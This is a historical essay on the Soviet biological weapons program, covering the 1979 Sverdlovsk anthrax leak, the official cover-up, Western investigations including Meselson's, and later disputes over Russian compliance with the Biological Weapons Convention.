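Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, a collection of translated Kremlin documents, and Leitenberg both give the month as October, so the March date in Zilinskas's later study is probably a mistake. Pasechnik told British officials that Biopreparat was a weapons network far larger than they had suspected, and that its scientists were engineering new pathogens.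 Defectors have reasons to impress their hosts, and he knew some of the story only secondhand. For instance, he had never read the memorandum that supposedly started the program, and relied on what friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him about it. He did, however, have firsthand knowledge of his own institute.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. After negotiations that took the rest of the year, Western experts toured four sites in January 1991. They met denials and evasions, and found laboratories without their equipment and large production tanks that had been cleaned and sterilized. The condition of the tanks did not prove what they had held. The visit was the Soviet government's chance to show that Pasechnik was wrong, but Hoffman reports that the experts left more suspicious than before.

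Alibek arrived in the United States in the fall of 1992. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988, a higher post than Pasechnik's, and had seen more of the production side. He confirmed the outline of Pasechnik's account and later made it famous with his book *Biohazard*.

The documents in Hoffman's collection are a different kind of evidence because Soviet officials wrote them for one another. Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff, kept these papers on arms control, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. In January 1990 Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected to a Foreign Ministry proposal to exchange information with the Americans. He denied that there had been an accident at the Sverdlovsk compound and argued that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's past statements that it had never had biological weapons. On 15 May, the day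 after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev with a short history of the program.

These papers can also be misleading. Hoffman finds Zaikov's letter highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their own president as well as to foreigners. But a misleading internal letter can still be incriminating if the facts its author felt obliged to admit are serious enough.

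### How far to trust Alibek

Historians of the program use Alibek's testimony but correct parts of it. In *Biohazard*, he describes preparations in 1988 to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that this project began in the 1970s and stalled, and that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. Leitenberg adds that the missile did not come up in Alibek's debriefings by American officials, and that US intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. The two historians also reject as spurious Alibek's suggestion that the Red Army used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942.

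His mistakes about the number and timing of deaths among the ceramics workers in Sverdlovsk fit the same pattern. They concern things he did not see and tend to make the program seem more fearsome or the story more dramatic. His account of Biopreparat's structure, its factories and his own duties deserves considerable trust, and other former employees support much of it. He is less reliable on missiles, wartime history and the inside of Compound 19.

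The case for a treaty violation would hold without Alibek's account. Pasechnik had described the program three years before Alibek left Russia, and the Kremlin papers are independent of both men.

### The vaccine defence

In 1979 people outside the Soviet Union had none of this evidence, only rumors of an outbreak. Even a perfect investigation of the outbreak would not have established what work Compound 19 was doing.

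Officials later claimed a lawful purpose, developing a vaccine. That is hard to do without live anthrax, because researchers need to expose vaccinated animals to the disease to see whether they survive. Meselson guessed that the release happened because staff had been exposing monkeys to anthrax, which a vaccine laboratory might do as well as a weapons laboratory.

The amount that escaped, less than a gram, does not show whether the stock was large or small. A lawful laboratory could have held that much, but a large plant can also have a tiny leak if someone stops the machines in time. The genome from the autopsy specimens is just as ambiguous because it looks like that of a natural strain. A vaccine developer would use such a strain, but the Soviet military also used one in the weapons it stockpiled.

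The vaccine explanation may be partly true. The Soviet program had combined defensive and offensive work since its early years, and an army that intends to handle anthrax needs a vaccine for its own people. Refuting this explanation therefore requires showing that vaccines and other peaceful work could not account for everything the program was doing.

Katayev's papers come close to showing this. Leitenberg points out that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying stockpiles and the production lines that filled weapons. The leaders expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. Vaccine research does not require lines for filling munitions. In a letter to Gorbachev that Leitenberg quotes, Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Ministry of Defence had twelve "recipes" and the means for using them. Article I bans weapons and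 delivery equipment with no exception for peaceful purposes, so whether they violated it does not depend on how much anthrax a vaccine needs.

Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive program in April 1992. That September, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain conceding the Soviet violation and promising access to military sites. The confession is more credible because it matched internal Soviet papers written years earlier and embarrassed generals who were still in their posts. Russia badly needed Western goodwill in 1992, which could have given it a reason to invent a confession to please its creditors.

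The evidence about Compound 19 is less direct. The site belonged to the ministry that, according to Zaikov, had the recipes and the means of delivery. Leitenberg and Zilinskas list the Sverdlovsk institute among the ministry's biological weapons facilities, and Yeltsin described it the same way in his private admission to President Bush. Together these make a weapons purpose for the site very probable, but they cannot establish what people were doing in a particular room on 2 April 1979. Russia never provided the access it had promised, and the military institutes stayed closed.

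### What the weapons were for

The Soviet Union was making biological weapons, but how it meant to use them is unclear. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists, who had not been cleared to see the war plans and guessed from conversations with military colleagues. Some thought the weapons were meant for a nuclear war with the United States, to be used against the survivors. A good many named China as the target. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union built no tactical biological weapons, the kind meant for fighting between small units. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the two historians as unable to say definitively whether the target was America, China or Europe, or why the program existed.

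The evidence makes deterrence an unlikely purpose. A weapon deters only if the other side knows about it, and Zilinskas points out that Moscow gave up that benefit by hiding the program. Retaliation in kind also makes little sense as a purpose once the United States had destroyed its own stocks, though Soviet officials who believed the KGB's briefings may have thought they were preparing for it. Leitenberg considers the standby factories a sign that the military did intend to use the weapons in some contingency. But the program may also have continued on its own momentum without anyone having a serious plan, a possibility Leitenberg has raised too, calling it an acquisition program run amok.

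The Soviet government was pursuing "unethical ends" even though many of the people involved thought they were defending their country. Their sincerity counts against calling them malicious. Several former scientists also told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who promoted the program, had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and research money. But a member of the BWC may withdraw on three months' notice if it believes its supreme interests are in danger, so Soviet leaders who truly thought the Americans were cheating could have accused them and left. Instead, they kept the protection of a treaty under which other countries had given up such weapons, and continued building their own.

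### A weapon that nobody fired

The Soviet program meets the definition of misuse at the stages of possession and preparation. The release is a less obvious case, because nobody attacked Sverdlovsk and the people who died were citizens of the state that owned the anthrax.

Governments can misuse technology against their own people, as a police state does when it uses surveillance against its critics, so the victims' Soviet citizenship does not rule out misuse. Their nationality is useful mainly as evidence that the state did not want to kill them, and it would not have wanted to kill foreigners either if the wind had carried the spores over a border. The Soviet government still wronged the people of Sverdlovsk by exposing them to a danger they had not agreed to and could not know about, for a purpose it had promised other governments it did not have. That exposure would have been wrong even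 if the filters had never failed.

A more serious difficulty is that there was no attack. Analysts who worry about misuse usually have in mind someone who wants to cause harm and must be stopped, by denying them materials or threatening punishment. The technician and the supervisor in the filter story had nothing to gain from the leak, so no threat could have deterred them. If misuse means using a weapon on people, Sverdlovsk was not misuse, and counting its dead alongside the victims of an attack would be misleading.

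However, one can argue that making a banned weapon is itself the wrongful act, and that the leak was a side effect of it. The BWC supports this view because it prohibits development and production whether or not anyone uses the result. The wording of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition also supports it, since it requires an unethical purpose and a harm but does not require that the harm be the purpose. Similarly, if a man is building a bomb in his apartment and it goes off early and kills the family next door, few people would judge the deaths as they would deaths from a gas explosion, even though he did not mean to kill anyone in the family.

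Many American states go further and apply the felony murder rule, under which a death during certain serious crimes counts as murder even if it was unintended. The rule has many critics because it can punish a person for bad luck. The Model Penal Code replaced it with a presumption, which the defense can rebut, that someone who kills while committing one of several listed crimes acted with extreme recklessness.

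The side-effect argument should not cover every death that illegal weapons work causes. If a forklift had crushed a worker in an illegal weapons plant, the death would have been a side effect of the illegal work, but it would be odd to call it a misuse of biology. Lawyers deal with such cases by asking whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct wrong. An anthrax leak passes this test more easily than a forklift accident does, since the danger of anthrax is the reason for banning it as a weapon. But a lawful vaccine laboratory could also have held a gram of spores and released them over the same neighborhood through a faulty air system, in which case the same deaths would have occurred without any illegality.

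Whether the weapons purpose increased the danger depends on what was going on in the building, which nobody has established. If Alibek is right that the site was a factory working three shifts a day, the weapons purpose increased the danger directly, because a vaccine project has no need to run production machinery around the clock in a city. If Meselson's guess about experiments on monkeys is right, the connection is looser, because a lawful program could have included such experiments. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's Russian sources also describe production equipment, which favors the factory account. On balance, it is reasonable to treat the deaths as harm from misuse, in the sense that they followed from the preparation of a forbidden weapon. This claim is less secure than the claim that the program broke the treaty, and it does not mean the release was an attack.

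### Whether the violation has ended

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's duty under Article II of the BWC to destroy or convert its biological weapons. In its latest annual report on arms control compliance, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program and is violating Articles I and II. It described the Soviet program as "absorbed, not dismantled". The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs noted that the department first explicitly accused Russia of having an offensive program in 2021.

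The published report gives some grounds for the finding. In its yearly declarations to other treaty members, Russia has repeatedly reported nothing new about its biodefense work and has never disclosed the military sites. Russian law makes it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet program. Expensive renovation continued in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses as weapons. These facts are suspicious but do not prove the finding, since a new laboratory building can serve defensive research and a government may hide a discontinued program out of embarrassment. The report does not identify a weapon, a stockpile or a production line.

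The United States has a mixed record on such charges. In January 1984 the Reagan administration correctly told Congress that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological program. The same report accused Moscow of involvement in producing and using toxins, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet program had not produced the fungal toxins at issue. Their 2012 verdict on Russia was more cautious than the State Department's. They thought that parts of an offensive program may have survived, but also that the situation might be better than people feared. Leitenberg has since become blunter. *The Unravelling* (2026), an article mainly about chemical weapons, quotes him as saying that Russia "does not care" about either convention.

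Russia rejects the accusation. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the 2021 report as lacking conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, the official position has been that even the Soviet Union had only a defensive program, which contradicts what Yeltsin conceded. Vorontsov (2025) praised the BWC as one of the pillars of international security in his *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* at the United Nations in October 2025.

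Moscow has also made accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev cited newly declassified American documents to support the claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military work. He mentioned a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. In October a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers, according to *МИД* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster RT. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, regards Russia's allegations about Western "biolabs" as a long-standing disinformation campaign.

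Even an accurate map of laboratories that study anthrax would not prove a violation, since public health laboratories study anthrax too. The same caution applies to suspicions about Russia. In 2026 a worker at a Russian plague laboratory died of pneumonia, and the authorities denied a laboratory accident. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization wanted to know what had killed her and why officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. These questions are natural given the anti-plague institutes' past, but her death alone is not evidence of weapons work.

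## Concealment: the deliberate act that followed the accident

Within two weeks of the release, residents of Sverdlovsk knew there was anthrax in the city. Officials told them it came from meat. The Soviet government kept to that explanation for the rest of its existence, adding detail when foreigners asked for it. The release was an accident, but Soviet officials chose to conceal it, and the concealment may itself have caused harm.

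### What officials told the city

Officials used posters, newspapers and local radio to warn residents against meat from private sellers. Police at highway checkpoints confiscated uninspected meat coming in from the south. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces a leaflet that one district health service printed in 20,000 copies on 18 April. The chief physician who signed it listed skin, intestinal and lung forms of the disease. She explained how people catch the skin and intestinal forms but not the lung form. She also urged anyone with suspicious symptoms to seek medical help at once, which was good advice whatever the source of the outbreak.

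Families learned little more. Lazar Karsayev, a 64-year-old worker at the ceramics factory, went home one April morning with what doctors called a bad cold and died a few days later. His relatives watched the burial under police guard. Doctors told them he had died of anthrax, CBS News reported, but nobody told them how or why he had caught it.

The KGB then seized the hospital and public health records, which made the official story hard to check and deprived doctors elsewhere of the case files from an extremely rare kind of epidemic.

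### The medical response

The emergency response was large. According to Meselson and colleagues, a district emergency commission took charge first, and a regional commission that included a Soviet deputy health minister replaced it around 10 April. From 12 April, most suspected cases went to city hospital No. 40, which set aside areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors there treated patients with several antibiotics, anti-anthrax globulin and artificial respiration. Teams from hospitals and factories visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, and gave the households the antibiotic tetracycline as a precaution.

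In mid-April, clinics in Chkalovskiy, the southern district where most patients lived, began offering an anthrax vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55. About 80% of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

Some of the cleanup makes little sense as a response to contaminated meat. Fire brigades washed trees and building exteriors, and workers asphalted several unpaved streets. Officials may have suspected that spores had settled from the air, though they might simply have been worried and cleaned whatever they could reach.

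According to early Western reports, the army took over the hospitals. The CIA treated the almost exclusive use of military forces as evidence of a weapons accident, but the researchers who went to the city found that military personnel had taken little or no part in the medical work. If so, the people in Sverdlovsk who knew most about anthrax left the epidemic to doctors who had probably never seen an inhalational case.

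### Whether secrecy cost lives

Secrecy caused no infections, so it caused deaths only if some of the patients who died would have survived without it.

*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) gives the best account of the first days. It records Meselson's meetings with four Soviet physicians who had worked on the epidemic. They told him that local doctors had diagnosed the first two patients with intestinal blockage and discovered the mistake when they operated. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, arrived from Moscow on 6 April. At first he did not suspect anthrax, which usually appears in summer. He made a provisional diagnosis on 7 April, and laboratory tests confirmed it on 10 April (11 April in the later study).

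If that account is honest, nobody had told Nikiforov about a leak, and the doctors spent several days working out what someone at Compound 19 could have told them by telephone. But the four physicians were defending the meat explanation when they gave this account, so it is weak evidence of what they knew. Some Sverdlovsk physicians publicly questioned the meat explanation from 1990 onward, but that does not show that any of them had known about a leak in 1979.

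The case table that Meselson's team published gives a rough idea of how much a warning might have achieved. At least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill on 12 April or later, ten days or more after the release, so there was time to give them antibiotics before symptoms appeared. But the tetracycline went to patients' households, and the Soviet physicians said that no two patients had come from the same household. Many victims shared a workplace or a neighborhood instead, and ten of the patients worked in the same building at the ceramics factory. A program organized around households would have missed most of the people at risk. If officials had disclosed the release, doctors would have known to treat everyone who had been downwind.

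The vaccination drive reached the right district, but it did not begin until mid-April. The Soviet physicians thought immunity took 12 to 14 days to develop, so the drive could have protected only the last few victims.

Warning the doctors would probably have saved some lives, but nobody can say how many. Even fully informed doctors might have stopped the antibiotics too early, because textbooks understated the incubation period. The claim that officers knew of the leak on the first night rests on Alibek's secondhand account. The delay in diagnosis and the focus on meat are documented, but it is an inference that someone could have warned the doctors and chose not to.

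### The version for foreigners

In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry what had happened. The ministry replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected livestock, sold in violation of veterinary rules. By then White House leaks had turned the question into a public accusation, and TASS answered with the article "A Germ of Lying". Washington rejected the explanation and proposed confidential talks between medical specialists from the two countries, according to the cables that Wampler and Blanton collected.

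That May, Nikiforov and the epidemiologist Ivan Bezdenezhnykh published an article in a Soviet microbiology journal that traced the outbreak to contaminated animal feed. They did not give the number of patients or mention any deaths. In September the magazine *Man and the Law* reported that a court had sentenced two people for slaughtering sick animals and selling the meat. The two may have been guilty, since livestock south of the city did have anthrax, but the claim that such sales had caused the epidemic was false.

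In April 1988, Nikiforov and two colleagues presented a much fuller version to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They classed 79 of the 96 cases, including all 64 deaths, as intestinal anthrax and the other 17 as skin anthrax. They blamed a 29-ton lot of badly sterilized bone meal from a processing plant at Aramil, outside the city, which farmers had fed to their animals.

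The visitors also said that almost no children fell ill because families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat. In a report subtitled "The Deception Continues", CIA analysts dismissed a similar explanation, that so many victims were men because men got the largest portions and had stomachs damaged by drinking.

### Why Meselson believed it, and why he stopped

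Meselson had other reasons besides the textbook incubation period for taking the meat account seriously. The Soviet Union had reported 2,607 anthrax outbreaks in livestock between 1971 and 1980. Contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio in 1952. In the Russian city of Yaroslavl, 27 people had died in 1927, probably after eating infected sausage. Donald Ellis, an American scientist who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, told journalists he had been unaware of any outbreak at the time.

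Meselson also distrusted the accusers. Most of the American evidence was classified, and it came from the same intelligence agencies that had accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Meselson had helped show that the yellow rain samples were bee droppings.

In his 1988 article, Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He thought further Soviet documentation could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the epidemic was natural, and he wanted specialists to review the autopsy material and interview survivors. In 1994 he and his colleagues recalled finding the case presented at the 1988 meetings plausible but in need of more evidence. That recollection is fair but incomplete, because his 1988 article leaned further toward the Soviet side.

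In the 1986 memo, Meselson recorded that lymph nodes around the victims' lungs, as well as those around the intestines, were black and dead. The summary he published two years later mentioned only the intestinal nodes. He had written in the memo that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields, and the physicians had assured him that the lungs themselves were undamaged. But damage to the chest nodes later proved to be the main sign that the victims had inhaled the spores.

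After Meselson briefed American officials in September 1986, the State Department commented that he had not pursued "tough questions" with his hosts. Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg later criticized him in *Plague Wars* for giving the Soviet explanation scholarly support. Wade (1994) was more generous in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, describing the Soviet assurances as a "cunning web of falsehoods" and crediting Meselson with reaching the opposite conclusion once he could investigate.

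Meselson's critics are right that he relied on witnesses and photographs that the Soviet government had selected, but he was also right that the public evidence could not settle the matter. American analysts were correct about the airborne release, but they wrongly attributed the later deaths to meat, and their early reports included an explosion for which no good evidence has emerged.

Meselson changed his view when his team reached the city in 1992 and examined the preserved autopsy tissue. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), he accepted that the victims had inhaled the spores and wrote that suspicion "naturally focuses on the facility". He was still puzzled by the skin cases and the absence of deaths among people under 21. When the map of the victims appeared the next year, he called it "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to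 Military Lab*.

### What Yeltsin said

Boris Yeltsin made his public admission in an interview that the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published on 27 May 1992. It was not just a translator's footnote in his autobiography, as is still sometimes claimed. JPRS (1992), a US government translation service, published the interview in English a month later. Asked why he had kept quiet about weapons work in Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin replied that nobody had asked him. He recalled that the official conclusion had blamed "some dog" for carrying the anthrax, although the KGB "had already admitted" that military developments were the cause.

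Wampler and Blanton reprint a different translation, in which the admission came "later". If the KGB admitted the cause before the official conclusion appeared, the government's story was a lie from the start. If it admitted the cause afterwards, some of the officials who first blamed infected animals may have believed what they were saying.

Before he had read the interview, the arms control scholar John Steinbruner wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg that it would matter whether the KGB had specified an airborne release at the time (Steinbruner 1992). That would help to show whether the Soviet visitors of 1988 had given an accurate but incomplete account or had misrepresented the facts.

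The interview does not settle this, because Yeltsin gave no date for the KGB's admission, did not say who had made it and did not mention the air. Reporters and scientists have read him differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), the KGB had admitted the truth privately while officials were telling the world otherwise. In Meselson's 1993 paraphrase, Yeltsin asked the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, to investigate, and the KGB admitted the cause later. Either way, the autopsies show that the diagnosis presented in 1988 was wrong, but it is unclear which of the visitors knew that.

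Yeltsin also had a personal interest in blaming the military and quoting the KGB, because doing so helped to clear him. He had run the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and in the year before the interview Russian newspapers had printed about a dozen articles alleging a cover-up and asking what he had known. His statement is good evidence that the leadership no longer believed the meat story, but it adds little about how the release happened.

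The military never accepted it. In a 1998 newspaper interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior defense ministry official, maintained that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He said he had compared three explanations on a computer, and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest. He also claimed that nobody at the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

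### Rival labels with legal consequences

Who was responsible for the outbreak depended on whether it was natural, an accident or a treaty violation. If it was natural, the blame fell on a feed plant and a few meat sellers. If it came from an accident in vaccine research, the army would have been answerable to the families, but the Soviet Union would not have broken the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). If the accident happened in weapons production, other members of the treaty could have formally accused the Soviet Union of violating it.

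The label affected the families financially. In *A Deputy's Request*, Mishustina told Yeltsin that each bereaved family had received 50 rubles and argued that the military should pay more. The title of the April 1992 law that promised better pensions refers to citizens who died of the disease in Sverdlovsk in 1979, without naming a cause. According to Wampler and Blanton, survivors had apparently still not received the increase by 2001.

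American officials were also deciding how to classify the release. In October 1979 the CIA found too little evidence to blame the reported deaths on "unlawful storage" of a weapons agent. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency was arguing that the release had been too large for peaceful research, and around 1982 government lawyers examined how to bring a formal charge. The size of the release therefore mattered legally. The Defense Intelligence Agency later put it at up to 10 kilograms, while Meselson's estimate of less than a gram was consistent with defensive work. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. In 1994 an American official told reporters that the question of a formal violation was still open, although Russia had by then conceded that the Soviet program broke the treaty.

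Anyone classifying the event in the 1980s therefore had to choose among labels supplied by governments with a stake in the answer. The Soviet authorities held the medical evidence and the US government kept most of its case secret, so outsiders could not check either account. The Soviet government was more at fault, because only it had seized hospital records.

### Where concealment belongs

If officers knew that spores had escaped over a neighborhood and kept quiet, they accepted a danger they understood, and the harm from concealment is harder to call accidental. Krueger's remark that a known side effect is not an accident would then apply better to their silence than to the missing filter. The harm could still be called accidental because nobody is known to have wanted patients to die for lack of a warning, and some of the delay may have been honest confusion among doctors facing a rare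 disease.

The argument for classing the concealment as misuse is that it was intentional. Officials confiscated records and defended a false explanation abroad, which protected a banned program. PBS notes that the weapons work continued throughout the thirteen years of argument over the outbreak. Hoffman found in the Kremlin papers that Soviet leaders debated whether to keep concealing the wider program after Pasechnik's defection and decided to do so. However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse category concerns technology, whereas officials here mainly misused police power and public trust in doctors.

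The structural explanation for the cover-up is that officials shared incentives to hide the leak. Admitting it would have given a rival superpower evidence of a treaty violation, which the army, the KGB and the party all had reasons to avoid. A different KGB chief would probably have made the same choice. But rivalry alone does not make a cover-up succeed. The United States was in the same Cold War, and its scientists could petition the government in public. When nerve gas escaped from a US Army test site in Utah in 1968 and 6,000 sheep died, the incident gave momentum to a scientists' campaign for a review of American policy, and that review led to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

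Misuse best describes the seizure of records and the long defense of the meat story, if the term can cover the abuse of public institutions as well as of biology. The silence of the first days is harder to classify because the answer depends on who knew what. Concealment also calls for different remedies than the leak does. A second filter might have kept the spores inside the building, but for doctors to learn the truth once spores had escaped, the city's hospitals would have needed a right to information that the army could not overrule.

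## Structure: rivalry, secrecy and a race with one runner

The Soviet government hid the leak partly because of its rivalry with the United States. That rivalry is a less obvious explanation for why the army kept anthrax in Sverdlovsk, because by 1979 the United States had been out of the biological arms race for almost ten years. If it is the explanation, the deaths were a product of the arms race, and a more careful shift supervisor might only have postponed a similar disaster.

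### The rival that stopped

After Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched, and it began converting its weapons laboratories to other work. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, toured buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas recounts that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the place much as the Army had left it.

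Soviet decisions did not follow American ones closely. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, no other country had a program when the Soviet one began in 1928, and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. A real competition developed after the Second World War. Soviet troops had captured scientists from Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria, and Soviet leaders learned of the joint American, British and Canadian program. The first scientists at the Compound 19 institute started work in 1949, and Zilinskas describes the institute's main function as mass-producing germs for weapons.

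By the late 1960s, while the American program was still running, the Soviet one had stagnated. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the military command considered closing the program. Its great expansion came around 1971, after the Americans had stopped, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a simple arms race.

That expansion created Biopreparat, but the spores came from the older military branch. Rivalry therefore explains fairly well why the army set up a germ factory in Sverdlovsk in the 1940s, but it may not explain as well why the site still worked with anthrax thirty years later.

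### What Soviet leaders believed

Soviet leaders could have believed the race was continuing if they thought the Americans were cheating. The KGB told weapons scientists in briefings that they were, usually claiming that the United States had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Inspecting a closed laboratory could not refute this claim, because the claim already accepted that the laboratories had closed.

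Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, must have known from raw reports that the American program was over. They may not have told their subordinates or the civilians who made decisions. The GRU often exaggerated American military strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win money from the Politburo. Some officials may therefore have believed in a threat that others had invented or inflated.

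In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union, an article like that in a military journal would almost always have meant official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read the American one the same way. Analysts call this mirror imaging, assuming that an adversary thinks and behaves like one's own side. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals publicly alleged that the Americans had long been working on "genetic weapons", and cited US defense budget documents as evidence.

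However, Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never identified a place where an American offensive program could have been operating between 1971 and 1992. Twenty years of finding nothing should have weakened a sincere belief that the program existed. Yet in May 1990 Lev Zaikov was still telling Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same work. By then officials may have believed the claim, used it as an excuse or repeated it without examining it.

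### The American deception

American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian's notes on a talk by Leitenberg, says one aim was to mislead Soviet observers about which agent the Americans had tested near Johnston Island in the Pacific. After November 1969 the operation added the much more dangerous claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological program.

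Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says other government agencies knew nothing about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, before the BWC opened for signature. But the false information remained in Soviet files. Wellerstein points out that few people would believe a later message saying the earlier intelligence was fabricated.

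One of the channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000), a former intelligence analyst and Soviet specialist, connected the deception with a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify biological weapons work, and asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever". The timing makes an influence possible, but no known Soviet document links the decision to the false reports. Garthoff also found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American chemical and biological program. This suggests that Soviet leaders were already responding to a real American program before the false claim about a hidden one.

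Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, called the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes a stronger claim from the two historians, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. If it did, the American deception helped create the stocks or production lines that the Sverdlovsk spores came from.

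The newspaper reports that Soviet officials "appear to have increased" anthrax production because of the false belief, which is a stronger claim than the historians' "may have". Leitenberg is more cautious still, writing in his own article that the Central Committee papers obtained in 2006 never mention the deception and do not show whether it affected policy. Those papers begin in 1986, fifteen years after the main decision, so the omission proves little. Leitenberg has also said that no informant had heard of the operation, but former Biopreparat scientists were unlikely to have known what a GRU source was reporting.

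Zilinskas seems to have given the deception little weight by 2016. His study lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and the deception is not among them. The false messages overlapped with the years when the leadership was deciding, and they probably helped anyone who wanted to argue that the Americans were cheating. There is no good evidence that the program would have been much smaller without them.

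### Scientists who needed a weapon to sell

The main alternative explanation is domestic. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Lysenko lost official protection in 1964, but many of his followers kept their posts. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Biologists who understood it needed money, equipment and political protection, all of which the armed forces could provide.

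Yuri Ovchinnikov was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo and also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. In 1970 or early 1971, by Pasechnik's secondhand account, he wrote to the Central Committee that national defense required the new biology and a long-term commitment comparable to that for the nuclear program. He supposedly explained that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the program's most influential promoter.

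A former student said that Ovchinnikov impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, with his imagination and knowledge. Brezhnev did not examine military proposals closely. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, recalled that Brezhnev trembled during exercises when he had to make a decision about nuclear weapons, and left force requirements to the defense minister. Brezhnev's support still mattered because officials would carry out a policy without questioning it once they heard that "there is an opinion" at the top.

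The General Staff needed its own advocate, and General Yefim Smirnov had reasons to become one. He had run the military's biological work since the 1950s, and some of his colleagues thought the work was pointless because the country now had so many nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave him a new argument for his directorate. The scientists also got what they wanted in 1974, when a second, civilian edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

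The rivalry still matters under this explanation. Ovchinnikov could present genetic engineering as a weapon by warning that the Pentagon would use it. Even if his motive was to rebuild Soviet biology, he used the American threat to persuade the generals, and it worked because they were used to copying American technology. Interviews with former Soviet planners suggest that they did so in many fields, including missiles and early warning systems.

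The incentive did not depend entirely on Ovchinnikov. Alexander Baev, another leading biologist, was following the same American discoveries and remembered being struck by news that Congress had granted $10 million for genetics. According to Leitenberg, Baev and two other colleagues joined Ovchinnikov in appealing to the Central Committee. If Ovchinnikov had stayed out of politics, another academician might have made the same offer, though probably with less success. The incentive was structural in this sense, but it came from how the Soviet state funded science, and a treaty with the United States would not have removed it.

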